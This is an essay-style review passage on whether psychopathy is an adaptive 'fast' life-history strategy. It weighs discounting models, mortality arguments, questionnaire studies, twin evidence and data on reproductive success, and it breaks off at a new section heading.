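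People in experiments discount far more steeply than that. A discount rate k of 0.013 per day, or about 4.7 per year, lies between the averages for the non-offenders and the prisoners in the New Zealand study. With the hyperbolic formula from the first section, this rate leaves 1/(1 + 0.013 × 365) of a reward's value after a year, or about 17 percent. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite a comparison based on 53 countries, in which people took 46 percent off the value of a reward a year away. The average yearly risk of death in those countries was 0.148 percent, roughly a three-hundredth of that discount.

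| Source of the discounting | Value left after one year |
|---|---|
| Hazard of 2 percent a year | 98% |
| Hazard of 7.4 percent a year | 93% |
| Average of 53 countries | 54% |
| New Zealand non-offenders | 40% |
| k = 0.013 per day | 17% |
| New Zealand prisoners | 12% |

If the risk of death were the only reason to discount, a reward delayed by a year would keep a share of its value equal to the chance of surviving that year. A k of 0.013 per day would then make sense only if 83 in every 100 people died within the year.

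Life was more dangerous in the past, but not by enough to close the gap. Ellis and Kramer mention five small-scale societies in which only 33 to 56 percent of children live to 15. Even the lowest figure, 33 percent, implies an average hazard of 7.4 percent a year, so a reward delayed by a year would still keep 93 percent of its value.

Mortality is also too low to make cheating the better strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threshold discount factor was 0.5. If rounds are a year apart and death is the only reason to discount, a player's discount factor falls below 0.5 only if they are more likely than not to die before the next round. A 2 percent yearly risk of death gives a discount factor of 0.98. Even falling below the threshold of 0.91, which applies when victims notice one act of cheating in ten, requires a yearly risk of about 9 percent. Most people deal with their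 neighbours much more often than once a year, so the yearly risk would have to be higher still.

Even people who survive can lose a future reward, because debtors break promises, thieves steal savings and food rots. These risks may well be greater where life is dangerous, and they could justify much steeper discounting than the risk of death does. But distrusting promises is no reason for someone to neglect his health, since he will still have his own body if he survives.

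Mell and colleagues found a reason for impatience that involves no risk. A resource can bring further benefits as soon as it is obtained, and anyone who waits for it loses those benefits in the meantime. Food builds muscle that helps to get more food, and a homeless person who can pay for a room sleeps better and finds work more easily. In the simplest version of their model, an animal should stop growing when the yearly return on further growth has fallen to its hazard of death. Until then the return is higher than the hazard, so the animal loses more by waiting than mortality alone would suggest.

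They also assumed that each further unit of strength, shelter or equipment helps less than the one before, so people who own little gain the most from getting something soon. This could make poor people impatient even in a perfectly safe place, but the impatience should fade as they become better off. A lasting trait like psychopathy would need further explanation.

### A rule for when to wait

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, take this reasoning further. They argue that evolutionary biology, psychology, economics and machine learning all study the same decision and that a single rule solves it. Waiting usually makes a reward larger, while discounting makes it worth less. If R is the size of the reward at time t and G is the fraction of its value that survives discounting, then the present value is:

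V = R × G

Waiting increases present value as long as the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, so the best policy is to act once the growth rate has fallen to the discount rate.

In one of their examples, a reward grows by the same amount every year and the discount rate is 5 percent. The reward's percentage growth rate after t years is 1/t, which falls to 5 percent in year 20, so that is the best time to collect it. An agent who could take the reward in year 15 should wait until year 20, because the reward grows by a factor of 1.33, more than the 1.28 needed to offset five years of discounting. In year 20, the same agent should not wait another five years, because the reward would grow by a factor of only 1.25. The discount rate is the same in both cases, but a psychologist who saw only the second choice might call the agent impatient.

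People who seem to discount the future steeply may therefore believe, accurately, that waiting brings little. Tannira and Bettencourt think this may help explain why discount rates differ between goods and why they predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly. For example, people should seem less patient about food, which spoils, than about money, which can earn interest. Similarly, if prisoners and other people have had different experiences with promised money, a difference in their measured discount rates may reflect what they expect from waiting rather than how patient they are.

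Uncertainty also slows the effective growth of a reward. For someone averse to risk, Tannira and Bettencourt put the effective rate at:

g − ησ²/2

Here g is the average growth rate, σ its volatility and η the strength of the person's risk aversion. If savings grow by 5 percent a year on average with a volatility of 20 percent, and η is 2, the effective rate is only 1 percent. A 2 percent hazard of death then makes waiting a mistake, although it wouldn't if the 5 percent were certain. The effect is strongest near the minimum a person needs to live on. When the formula includes this minimum, someone with twice the minimum has double the usual risk aversion, and someone 10 percent above it has eleven times the usual level.

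Their model can also produce the hyperbolic curve found in laboratory studies. If people don't know the hazard and average over many possible values, their discount rate falls as the delay grows. If those values follow an exponential distribution, the discount curve is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average hazard. This explains the curve's shape, but mortality is still no better an explanation of its steepness, because a k of 4.7 per year implies an event about every eleven weeks, which is far too frequent to be a risk of death.

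Delay affects losses differently because people dread them. Waiting for an injection is unpleasant in itself, so some people would rather have it today. Tannira and Bettencourt treat dread as discomfort that builds up during the wait, and they show that it makes people discount losses less steeply than gains. They don't discuss psychopathy, but their formula implies that someone who feels little dread should discount future punishments more steeply than other people do, even if they are equally patient about rewards.

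The rule also applies to longer-term choices such as when to retire. If wages level off in later life and the risk of death rises with age, it puts the best retirement age between 62 and 67, close to actual ages in the United States. But to get that result, Tannira and Bettencourt had to assume a lower death rate at 65 than official life tables give. When a person can divide resources between using them now and investing them, as a saver does, the rule reproduces a standard result in economics for how fast consumption should grow.

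In machine learning, engineers usually choose an agent's discount factor for convenience. Tannira and Bettencourt show how that choice affects whether the agent explores. Suppose that a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 every time, while an untested one has a 20 percent chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives nothing. An agent that tries the untested option once loses 0.3 on average but learns which kind it is. If it is good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later turn, so the average gain is 0.1 a turn. Trying it is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.75, so a more impatient agent never does. Tannira and Bettencourt also suggest that a longer context window, the amount of material an AI system can consult at once, improves performance by reducing discounting, but an agent can consult more information without caring more about later rewards.

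The paper reports no new measurements. It shows that a rational agent could behave impatiently for many reasons, but not which of those reasons affect real people. It also treats impatience as a response to present circumstances, whereas psychopathic traits are fairly stable over a lifetime. Applying the rule to psychopathy requires assuming that childhood conditions permanently fix a person's patience.

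### Deaths that strike everyone alike

In evolution, the reward being discounted is offspring. Tannira and Bettencourt show that selection discounts future births at the rate r + m, where r is the population's growth rate and m is the hazard of death. Growth adds to the discount because a child born later makes up a smaller share of a growing population. In their example of a human-like life history, r is 1.8 percent, and an increase in fertility adds most to fitness at about age 26.4, less than a year before fertility peaks at 27.2.

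Tannira and Bettencourt conclude in their main text that higher mortality moves reproduction to younger ages. The claim is intuitive, and George Williams made a similar one about ageing in 1957, arguing that an animal that will soon be eaten gains little from a durable body. But a calculation in Tannira and Bettencourt's appendix undermines the simple version of their claim. If the hazard falls by the same amount at every age, r rises by exactly that amount, so r + m stays the same.

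The Euler–Lotka equation shows why. It gives the rate r at which a population with a certain way of life grows:

∫ exp(−ra) l(a) b(a) da = 1

Here l(a) is the chance of surviving to age a, and b(a) is the rate of births at that age. Suppose a new predator adds a hazard x at every age. Survival to age a becomes l(a) exp(−xa), and the equation holds again if r falls by x, whatever l(a) and b(a) are. The predator therefore lowers the growth rate of fast and slow strategies by the same amount, so whichever strategy grew faster before still does.

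*Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) illustrates this with imaginary bats and mice. A bat has a 60 percent chance of surviving to breed, and a mouse has a 20 percent chance. In each species, a fast type dies after breeding once, while a slow type can breed twice, with the same chance of surviving from the first breeding to the second. Every breeding produces five young.

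Safety gives the slow type no extra advantage here, because its growth factor is 1.17 times the fast type's in both species. The second chance does raise a bat's lifetime number of offspring by 60 percent, from 3 to 4.8, and a mouse's by only 20 percent, from 1 to 1.2. But the slow bats' population also grows faster, 3.51-fold in each time step compared with 1.17-fold for the slow mice. Offspring that arrive a step late therefore lose much more of their share among bats, which exactly cancels the benefit of the larger increase in offspring.

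Baldini complained in 2015 that researchers on human behaviour were relying on oversimplified predictions without examining the assumptions behind them. André and Rousset (2020), in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, used a very simple model to show that extrinsic mortality can affect the pace of life through its effect on competition in a crowded population, not by leaving little time to reproduce. This matters for psychopathy because the usual explanation of the fast strategy is that shortage of time.

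### How crowding changes the answer

No population can grow 3.51-fold at every step for long. Whether danger favours a fast life history depends on what eventually stops the growth.

Suppose, for example, that a female who matures at age T has 0.0068 × T daughters a year from then until she dies, so that waiting makes her more fertile. Waiting raises her fertility by a fraction 1/T per year, and by Tannira and Bettencourt's rule she should mature when this gain has fallen to r + m. The table gives the best age to mature when the hazard is 3 percent a year, and when it rises to 4 percent for the females named in the first column.

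| Who faces the extra hazard | What limits the population | Best age at 3% | Best age at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Only those not yet mature | Nothing | 20 | 18.1 |
| Only mature females | Nothing | 20 | 22.1 |
| Everyone | Crowding kills all ages equally | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone | Crowding reduces births at all ages equally | 33.3 | 25 |

The first row is the result from the Euler–Lotka equation. In the second and third rows, the extra danger affects only one stage of life. Danger before maturity favours maturing earlier, while danger after maturity favours maturing later. A violent neighbourhood where young adults kill each other but small children are fairly safe might therefore favour later reproduction, contrary to the usual account.

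The population is steady in the last two rows. When crowding kills all ages equally, an extra death from a predator replaces a death from crowding, and the best age to reproduce doesn't change. When crowding reduces births, the population growth rate stays at zero whatever the hazard, so the discount rate equals the hazard and greater danger favours earlier reproduction, as Williams would have expected.

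De Vries and colleagues made a similar comparison for ageing by simulating ten forms of population control. High extrinsic mortality favoured fast lives when crowding reduced the production of young or their chances of finding a place in the population, and slow lives when crowding killed established adults.

Ellis and Kramer use this result to answer the objection. They accept the mathematics but regard the case without crowding as unrealistic. In small-scale human societies, more children die as population density rises, so they expect danger to favour early reproduction in humans after all. This is a reasonable reply, since human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory and something must have held them down. But it works only if crowding harmed the young much more than adults. If the main limits on population were epidemics and wars that killed people of all ages, the case for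 the fast strategy would be weaker.

The reply also leaves the amount of discounting unchanged. Crowding affects whether a higher hazard makes selection favour earlier births, but in a steady population the resulting discount rate is no higher than the hazard, which is a few percent a year. Laboratory studies of patience find rates many times higher.

### Do individuals follow the pattern of species?

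Even if danger favours fast lives over many generations, it doesn't follow that a child in danger will develop a fast strategy. Stearns and Rodrigues (2020), in *On the use of 'life history theory' in evolutionary psychology*, concluded that we should not expect the way a trait responds during development to mirror the way selection changes its average.

In *Adaptation and plasticity in life-history theory*, Galipaud and Kokko (2020) are less dismissive but explain why the match can fail. A genetic adaptation to danger works without information about the surroundings, but a child who adjusts has to rely on cues, which may be misleading or go out of date before adulthood. The best response also depends on whether people stay where they grew up or move to places with different conditions. Galipaud and Kokko ask researchers to state exactly how crowding affects births and deaths before making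 predictions.

Ellis and Kramer call the assumption that individuals resemble species in this respect the "ecological gambit", a term they take from Del Giudice. They defend it by arguing that developmental change often comes first and selection then builds on it, so the two tend to move in the same direction. They add that this isn't guaranteed and researchers should test it in each case.

The evidence is fairly strong for the timing of births. In 22 small-scale societies, girls began to menstruate and had their first child about a year earlier for every 10 percent drop in the share of children who lived to 15. Selection over many generations could explain that pattern, but it couldn't explain differences within a family. In one study, sisters with more exposure to wartime activities had children faster and had more in total. Since sisters share parents and much of their upbringing, this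 is better evidence of an effect than a comparison between families.

Ellis, Reid and Kramer (2024), in *Two tiers, not one*, proposed that hunger and signs of danger have opposite effects on reproduction. Hunger delays puberty and reduces fertility, whereas people who have enough to eat but see others die young reproduce sooner and more often. A researcher who combines poverty, hunger and violence in a single score for a harsh childhood could therefore miss both effects. The distinction also makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can always attribute a late first birth after a hard childhood to hunger.

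The commentator Smith-Greenaway doubts that the response to death is an adaptation, and suggests instead that grief disrupts women's efforts to avoid pregnancy. Ellis and Kramer accept that this may explain some pregnancies soon after a death in the family, but they think it unlikely to explain effects that appear years later or that follow the deaths of people the women hardly knew.

Another commentator, Jones, argued that children's survival matters so much to human fitness that a strategy which endangers it almost never succeeds. This would count heavily against a fast strategy based on neglecting one's children. Ellis and Kramer answer with data from ten small-scale societies, in which fertility contributed more to fitness than the survival of infants and children did. A neglectful parent with many children could therefore gain fitness overall, although the data don't show that such parents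 usually do.

All of this evidence concerns puberty and childbearing, and much of it comes from women. For the theory of psychopathy to hold, the same experiences must also make people, especially men, callous and impatient. A woman who has her first child at 18 because she grew up in a war may still be devoted to that child and careful with money.

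## Do people high in psychopathy live fast?

If psychopathy is part of a fast life history, callous and impulsive people should also start having sex early, change partners often and invest little in their children. Psychologists have mostly tested this with questionnaires, usually the Mini-K. Its 20 statements describe a slow way of life, so people who disagree with most of them count as fast.

Some of the statements are about planning, such as "I am good at figuring out how things will turn out". Others are about warm relations with parents, help from relatives, contact with friends, and involvement in a community or a religion. One is about needing to feel attached to someone before being comfortable having sex with them.

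### How strong is the link?

*Living a fast life* (Jonason, Koenig and Tost, 2010) was an early test. It studied the Dark Triad, which is psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism as measured in the general population. Among 246 people, a life-history measure correlated with psychopathy but, to the researchers' surprise, with neither of the other two traits. A second study of 321 people found much the same pattern, but it measured life history by a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and by questions about risk-taking. It therefore showed that psychopathic people are short-sighted, which is what a fast life history was supposed to explain.

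In *I just cannot control myself*, Jonason and Tost (2010) linked psychopathy to poor self-control and disregard for future consequences in both of their samples, and took this as a sign of a fast strategy. They found the link for Machiavellianism in only one sample and for narcissism in neither.

Two larger studies used the Mini-K itself. Davis, Visser and colleagues (2018), in *The Relations between Life History Strategy and Dark Personality Traits*, surveyed 366 students in Ontario with an average age of 21. Horsten, Hilbig and colleagues (2022), in *Fast, but not so Furious*, surveyed 869 German adults aged 18 to 66. Both measured psychopathy with the Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements for each trait. A negative correlation in the table means people high in the trait tend to score as fast.

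| Trait | Davis and colleagues | Horsten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Sadism | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Narcissism | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A correlation of −0.40 means the two scores share 16 percent of their variance, and one of −0.27 means they share about 7 percent. The gap between the two studies is larger than it appears, because Horsten and colleagues used a method that corrects for unreliable measurement, which makes correlations stronger. A similar rough correction would strengthen the Canadian correlation from −0.40 to about −0.53. One possible reason for the gap is that the Canadian students answered everything in one survey, so a bad mood or a wish to look good could affect all their answers, whereas the Germans completed the Mini-K nearly four months after the psychopathy scale.

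Davis and colleagues also entered five dark traits into one regression to see what each predicted with the others held constant. Psychopathy remained the strongest predictor of a fast score (β = −0.30), followed by a willingness to risk physical harm for wealth and power (β = −0.24). Narcissism now predicted a slow score (β = 0.24), and Machiavellianism did not predict the score (β = 0.03). This suggests that being manipulative doesn't make someone fast unless they are also rash. Davis and colleagues note that the psychopathy scale in the Short Dark Triad mainly measures the impulsive, antisocial form of psychopathy.

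The German results don't fit that reading so well, since Machiavellianism had almost the same correlation as psychopathy. The strongest correlation (−0.46) was with "crudelia", a brutal kind of amorality. One statement on its scale is about not caring how others feel as long as one is having fun. Horsten and colleagues concluded that selfishness explains much of the link between dark traits and a fast score, and that enjoying others' pain has little to do with it.

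They mainly asked whether a fast strategy is what all such traits have in common, as some evolutionary psychologists had proposed. They measured 12 traits, including greed and spite, and estimated the common core in two ways. The Mini-K correlated −0.28 and −0.30 with that core, so the two shared less than 10 percent of their variance. Each of the 12 traits predicted the core at least as well as the Mini-K did, and all but narcissism would probably be expected to predict it better.

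### Are the questionnaires measuring the same thing twice?

Part of the correlation between psychopathy and a fast life is built into the scales. The Psychopathy Checklist gives points for promiscuity, many short marriages, early behaviour problems and juvenile delinquency, which life-history researchers might all count as signs of a fast strategy. Together with the three items on short-sightedness, these four items are worth 14 of the 40 points. If someone used the checklist to show that psychopaths are promiscuous and reckless from an early age, the result would be partly true by definition.

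The Short Dark Triad has the same problem to a lesser degree. One of its nine psychopathy statements is about enjoying sex with people one hardly knows, and the Mini-K includes one about needing attachment before sex. Someone who likes casual sex will tend to score as both psychopathic and fast, even if the two traits have nothing else in common. The scales also overlap on self-control, since the psychopathy scale covers impulsivity and the Mini-K covers planning and control. Callousness overlaps with the Mini-K too, because people who don't care about others are unlikely to report close friendships and an active part in their community. That might explain why crudelia had such a high correlation. Researchers could remove the overlapping statements from both scales and see how much of the link is left.

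The Mini-K also leaves out most of what biologists mean by a life history. It has no questions about when people matured or had their first child, how many children they have, or how long their relatives lived. Davis and colleagues even dropped its statement about the respondent's relationship with their own children, because their participants were students. Horsten and colleagues acknowledge the objection, citing the demographer Sear among others, and agree that future studies should combine questionnaires with facts about people's lives.

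They also argue in their defence that evolved tendencies need not produce their original results in a modern setting. Someone with a fast strategy who uses contraception might have no children at all, so measuring how people spend their effort could reveal more about their strategy than counting births. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If births don't have to match the strategy, researchers need other evidence that the Mini-K measures a reproductive strategy and not just a pleasant, well-organised personality.

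Questionnaires meant to measure life-history speed may instead measure personality. Horsten and colleagues cite a study in which the factor underlying these questionnaires correlated 0.53 with extraversion and 0.46 with conscientiousness, but only 0.24 with agreeableness and 0.21 with honesty and humility. A shy person who marries late and devotes himself to two children might therefore score as faster than a sociable person who has many affairs. Manson (2020), in *Is narcissism a slow life history strategy indicator?*, argues that the Mini-K and the longer battery it comes from may miss the quieter side of a slow strategy, and that whether narcissism looks slow depends on which questionnaire is used.

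Another problem is that the supposed parts of a fast life don't correlate strongly with each other. In a reanalysis of data from more than 4,200 people, *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* found only a small inverse correlation between competing for mates and the cluster of traits the Mini-K is meant to measure. If people varied along a single line from fast to slow, that correlation should have been strong. The paper recommends that researchers stop treating such scores as a measure of life-history speed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* argues more generally that the questionnaires are based on a confusion between a theory about how species allocate effort and a characteristic of individual people.

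### Does a hard childhood lead to psychopathy?

The theory also predicts that danger and disorder in childhood should make adults more psychopathic. PsyPost's *Psychopathy associated with complex reproductive success trade-offs and harsh childhood environments* (2018) describes a test of this in 196 female students. The psychologist Međedović found that childhood poverty and dysfunctional family relations were associated with psychopathic traits. In another study, he and his colleagues found that people high in psychopathy put particularly high effort into mating if they came from harsh surroundings. They concluded that psychopathy may be an adaptation to such conditions, but seeking more partners doesn't necessarily lead to more descendants.

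*Childhood instability primes women for "fast" reproductive strategies via psychopathy and impulsivity* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Lisa Bohon and colleagues tried to trace the path from childhood to sexual behaviour in 875 female students in California. The women reported any abuse or neglect before age 10, how distant their parents had been and how much crime there was in their neighbourhood. They also reported their age at first sex, number of partners and attitudes to casual and risky sex. Women with worse childhoods had more "fast" traits, and these traits explained about 22 percent of the link between childhood and sexual behaviour.

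The 22 percent figure is for several traits combined, including narcissism, Machiavellianism, impulsivity and neuroticism, so psychopathy's own share is unknown. Some of it may also be circular, because Bohon and colleagues used the Short Dark Triad, which counts liking casual sex towards psychopathy. Their results also raise doubts about the Mini-K, which they grouped with resilience, self-esteem and secure attachment as a measure of slow traits. These traits did not significantly predict more cautious sexual behaviour.

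*New research frames psychopathy as a potential survival adaptation* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Vlad Burtaverde and colleagues of 270 students, most of them women. Unlike the Canadian and German studies, it found no significant direct relationship between psychopathy and a fast score on a questionnaire about health, social support and planning. Students who had suffered more childhood trauma did score as faster, and this link was stronger in students high in psychopathy.

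Bohon's results suggest that hardship produces psychopathic traits, which then lead to a fast life, whereas in Burtaverde's, psychopathy changes how strongly people respond to hardship. Both teams say their findings support life-history theory, which shows how little the theory rules out. Burtaverde and colleagues interpret psychopathy as a trait that helps people survive. But a low score on their questionnaire means poor health, little support and few plans, so their result could equally mean that psychopathic people cope worse with trauma.

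The largest recent study separates childhood poverty from childhood unpredictability, which earlier work often combined. Virgil Zeigler-Hill and three colleagues asked 4,873 adults, mainly from the United States and Israel, how poor and how unpredictable their childhoods had been. *Remembering a chaotic childhood is linked to psychopathic traits, especially in men* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an unpredictable childhood had a medium-sized association with impulsive, reckless behaviour in adulthood and a small one with callousness. Both associations were somewhat stronger in men. Poverty had no meaningful association with recklessness after accounting for unpredictability. *Remembering chaos*, a summary by ISSID, a learned society for personality research, adds that the association between poverty and callousness was small and, with other factors held constant, opposite to the direction expected.

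These results better fit a theory in which children learn that waiting is rarely rewarded than one in which they respond to the risk of an early death. But the questions about harshness were mostly about money, and a poor neighbourhood can be safe, so violence might have had a different effect. If a single developmental switch controlled both callousness and impatience, the two should respond equally to childhood conditions, and the findings don't show that they do.

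All of these studies asked adults, at a single point in time, to recall their childhoods. A reckless or hostile person may remember an ordinary home as chaotic. Difficult children may also provoke harsher treatment, so the early signs of psychopathy could cause some of the hardship.

### Could parents' genes explain the link?

A father who is impulsive and callous is more likely to lose jobs, drink, quarrel and leave, so his children tend to grow up in disorder. They also tend to inherit his temperament through his genes. A researcher who compared families would therefore find more psychopathy among adults from chaotic homes, even if the chaos did not cause it.

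A rough calculation shows that genes could produce a correlation of about the size that researchers find. Suppose that half of the variation in psychopathy is heritable, that the effects of genes simply add up, and that people choose partners at random. Each parent's psychopathy then correlates 0.25 with the child's. If each parent's psychopathy also correlates 0.5 with how chaotic the home is, then chaos correlates with the child's later psychopathy at:

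0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25

Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 medium. If the connection between each parent's psychopathy and the state of the home were weaker, at 0.3, the result would be 0.15.

Studies of twins can help separate the two explanations. Twins who grow up together share a family income, a neighbourhood and, usually, whether their father is present. If these conditions set the pace of people's lives, twins should be more alike than their genes alone would make them. Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, cite a twin study in which a fast–slow factor was 65 percent heritable and the shared environment explained none of the variation. They add that few studies of childhood conditions control for genes, and that the associations often weaken or disappear in those that do.

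This is strong evidence against the idea that poverty or a missing father has a large and uniform effect on life-history speed, but it doesn't rule out every effect of upbringing. If a bad home harms only children with certain genes, twin studies count that effect as genetic. Some of the studies reviewed by Ene and colleagues found this pattern for callous traits. Parents may also treat one twin much worse than the other, and that difference isn't part of the shared environment. The adoption study described in the first section found signs of both influences.

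Even if childhood conditions were proven to increase psychopathy, the increase could be damage rather than an adaptation, as when malnutrition stunts growth. The life-history account needs evidence that the change helped people in those conditions leave more descendants.

### Do people vary in the way that species do?

The programme assumes that traits which go together across species also go together across people. Stearns and Rodrigues rejected the developmental version of this assumption, and Zietsch and Sidari reject it more broadly. They point out that the processes that make species differ are not the ones that make individuals differ. For example, Zietsch is taller than a rabbit because selection acted differently on his ancestors and the rabbit's over many generations. He is taller than his brother because he happened to inherit more gene variants that increase height. The brothers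 have the same ancestors, so differences in past selection can't explain why one is taller.

Selection can combine late breeding with careful parenting in elephants because elephants breed only with each other. Within a species, sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations, and it would also break up the traits that make up an inherited type of cheater. Zietsch and Sidari simulated selection that favoured particular combinations of traits. It produced only weak correlations, which vanished as soon as selection stopped. The correlations were weaker when more genes affected each trait, and thousands of genes affect most human traits.

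A gene that affects several traits can make them occur together, but Zietsch and Sidari think that such genes would produce a different pattern, in which problems tend to occur with other problems. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and many harm more than one trait. They note that schizophrenia and autism are positively correlated genetically, although Del Giudice's scheme places them at opposite ends of the fast–slow spectrum. On this view, callousness, poor planning and bad relationships might occur together because the same mutations contribute to all of them, not because the combination was ever useful.

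Trade-offs don't guarantee a fast–slow pattern either. A typist who speeds up makes more mistakes, yet fast typists tend to be more accurate than slow ones because some people are better at typing. Similarly, a healthy, well-fed person may be able to have more children than others and also look after them better. In a review of animal studies, traits that should go together according to the fast–slow theory had an average correlation of only 0.06 among individuals of the same species, and 0.02 in vertebrates.

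Zietsch and Sidari also complain of circular reasoning. Neurotic people worry and avoid risks, which sounds like a slow strategy, but researchers reclassified neuroticism as fast after finding that it correlated with supposedly fast traits, then counted the correlation as support. Bohon and colleagues likewise treat neuroticism as fast, whereas the Adaptive Calibration Model connects reckless behaviour with a stress system that hardly responds. If anxiety and fearlessness both count as signs of a fast strategy, almost any result will fit the theory.

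Del Giudice (2020), in *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences*, accepts much of this. He agrees that patterns across species don't automatically apply to individuals, and that predictions in the field have often been too simple. He also repeats a criticism by Nettle and Frankenhuis, who found that research on fast and slow people had become self-referential and disconnected from the mathematics of life histories.

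He still thinks the assumption is a plausible place to start, because individuals face the same trade-offs that shape their species. A person who has a child at 17 can't spend the same years acquiring skills, and someone who is always pursuing new partners has less time for the children he already has. Hormones and other developmental systems also adjust many traits together. If a mutation or a stressful childhood alters such a system, the traits should shift as a group, often in a direction that selection has favoured before. He blames the poor results in animals partly on careless testing. Exploring, for instance, can be a way of taking risks or of checking for hidden danger, but many researchers had assumed that it meant the same thing in every species.

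Much of the disagreement is therefore about genes and hormones that affect several traits. Del Giudice expects them to affect those traits mostly in useful combinations, in which case fast and slow people could exist. Zietsch and Sidari expect them mostly to spread damage across traits, so that what looks like a fast strategy may be a collection of weaknesses. Del Giudice calls his arguments preliminary and admits that nobody has worked them out formally. He also separates the modest claim that people vary partly along a fast–slow line from the stronger claim that danger changes a growing child the way it changes an evolving species. The account of psychopathy as a response to a dangerous childhood depends on the stronger claim.

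*A psychological model and measurement of the fast slow life history strategy* (2025) observes that the debate has mostly entrenched both sides. The two sides do agree on what better evidence would look like. Del Giudice says that to avoid circular reasoning, researchers must check any trait they call fast against tangible outcomes, such as people's number of sexual partners and their age when they had children.

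## Does psychopathy raise reproductive success, or is it a disorder?

If selection favoured psychopathy, psychopathic people should at some time have left more descendants than they would have without the trait. Records of children, deaths and victims are better evidence of this than questionnaires about fast living, which can't show it. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2012) and *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) set out what to expect if psychopathy is an adaptation, and what to expect if it is a disorder in Wakefield's sense, a harmful failure of an evolved mechanism. The table adds survival to their predictions.

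| Evidence | If an adaptation | If a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Children | At least as many as other people | Fewer |
| Survival | Perhaps shorter lives, if extra children make up for them | Shorter lives, with nothing to make up for them |
| Relatives | Psychopaths spare them, because they share genes | Psychopaths harm them more than other people do |
| Early development | No unusual signs of disturbance | More signs of disturbance |

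The prediction about children may not distinguish an adaptation from a disorder. Under the cheater model, psychopaths and cooperators have equal fitness on average, so an adaptation might bring no visible advantage. A disorder might not visibly reduce the number of children either. Schizophrenia is a standard example of a mental disorder, but *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, which used data from British volunteers, found a genetic correlation of only 0.002 between liability to schizophrenia and number of children. (A genetic correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how far the same genetic variants affect two traits.)

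### Do psychopathic people have more children?

Studies disagree on whether more psychopathic people have more children. Ene and colleagues found reports that they have more, that they have fewer, and that only those high in interpersonal traits such as charm and manipulation have more. These differences may arise partly because some studies sampled men and others women, and because many participants were young enough to have more children later.

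Međedović, Petrović and colleagues (2017), in *Interpersonal and Affective Psychopathy Traits Can Enhance Human Fitness*, counted the children of 181 male convicts. Men high in interpersonal traits had more children, while the other facets of psychopathy were associated with fewer. Lack of empathy and similar affective traits seemed to increase reproductive success only after a bad start in life. Ene and colleagues report that men high in these traits had more children if their parents had abused drugs or alcohol than if their parents hadn't. This is weak evidence that callousness increases reproductive success in harsh conditions. Of the 12 possible combinations of four facets and three kinds of family problem, three were significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, but 181 men are too few to estimate any of them well.

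A larger prison study, *Reproductive ecology of dark personalities* (Međedović, 2025), had a less favourable result. It surveyed 590 inmates of five Serbian prisons, most of them men. According to PsyPost's *Fertility outcomes differ among Dark Tetrad traits in criminal populations*, the more psychopathic inmates had fewer children, and their longer and more varied criminal careers accounted for the whole difference. Such careers were associated with lower fertility in men but not in women. Prison may be part of the reason, since it keeps men away from potential partners. Ancestral cheats didn't face prison, although their neighbours could exile or kill them.

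*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (Međedović and Hromatko, 2025) surveyed 690 Croatians outside prison, aged 21 to 66. The correlation between psychopathy and number of children was −0.01. A positive link appeared only in a model that held constant age, sex, education, social position, size of settlement and three other dark traits, including sadism. In that model, people one point higher on the five-point psychopathy scale had about 19 percent more children, and people one point higher on the sadism scale had about 16 percent fewer.

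Adjusting for age makes sense because older people have had more time to have children. Adjusting for sadism is harder to justify if we want to know how selection affects psychopathic people. Psychopathy and sadism correlate at 0.55, so someone high in one is usually high in the other, and their effects on reproductive success largely cancel. Međedović and Hromatko also found that more psychopathic people had their first child earlier, by about eight months per standard deviation, but again only with the other factors held constant.

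PsyPost's *Psychopathic men have more children, study finds* describes a survey by Kristopher Brazil and Anthony Volk of 253 men and 243 women aged 24 to 35. With participants this young, the finding may reflect timing more than total fertility, since a man who starts having children early will have more at 30 than his peers even if everyone eventually has two.

Studying people who have finished having children gives a better answer. Međedović's *Complex Relations Between Psychopathy and Fitness May Indicate Adaptive Trade-Offs* studied 187 people with an average age of 66.5. It counted their children and grandchildren, and asked about the health of the participants and their offspring. PsyPost reports that people with more psychopathic traits had more children, but that those children had more health problems.

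In PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits can enhance evolutionary fitness, new research suggests* (2017), Međedović proposes that psychopathy raises some components of fitness and lowers others, such as lifespan or care for children, and that this trade-off may be why people still differ in psychopathy. But a trade-off alone doesn't preserve differences. If one level of psychopathy gives the highest overall fitness, selection should move everyone towards it, unless the best level depends on conditions or on how common psychopathy is.

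### Why partners are a poor substitute for children

Researchers often measure reproductive success by counting sexual partners instead of children. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro argue that good looks, health and success in finding mates matter to selection only if they change the number or quality of a person's offspring. They report that people high in traits of the "cluster B" personality disorders, which include the antisocial and narcissistic ones, have three times as many sexual partners as other people. Some studies also find that such people have more children, but more partners don't necessarily mean more children. A man with nine partners and a one-in-ten chance of a child with each has 0.9 children on average, fewer than a man who has two children with his only partner. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro add that effective birth control and changes in the law have partly separated mating from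 reproduction.

Partner counts also leave out who the partners are. *Crime and Partnerships* (2008), which used Danish population registers, found that convicted men entered partnerships at the usual rate but were less likely to do so with women from well-off families. If such families give children a better start, a conviction could lower a man's fitness somewhat without reducing his number of partners. Most convicted men aren't psychopaths, however, so the study is only indirect evidence about the theory.

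### Shorter lives and worse parenting

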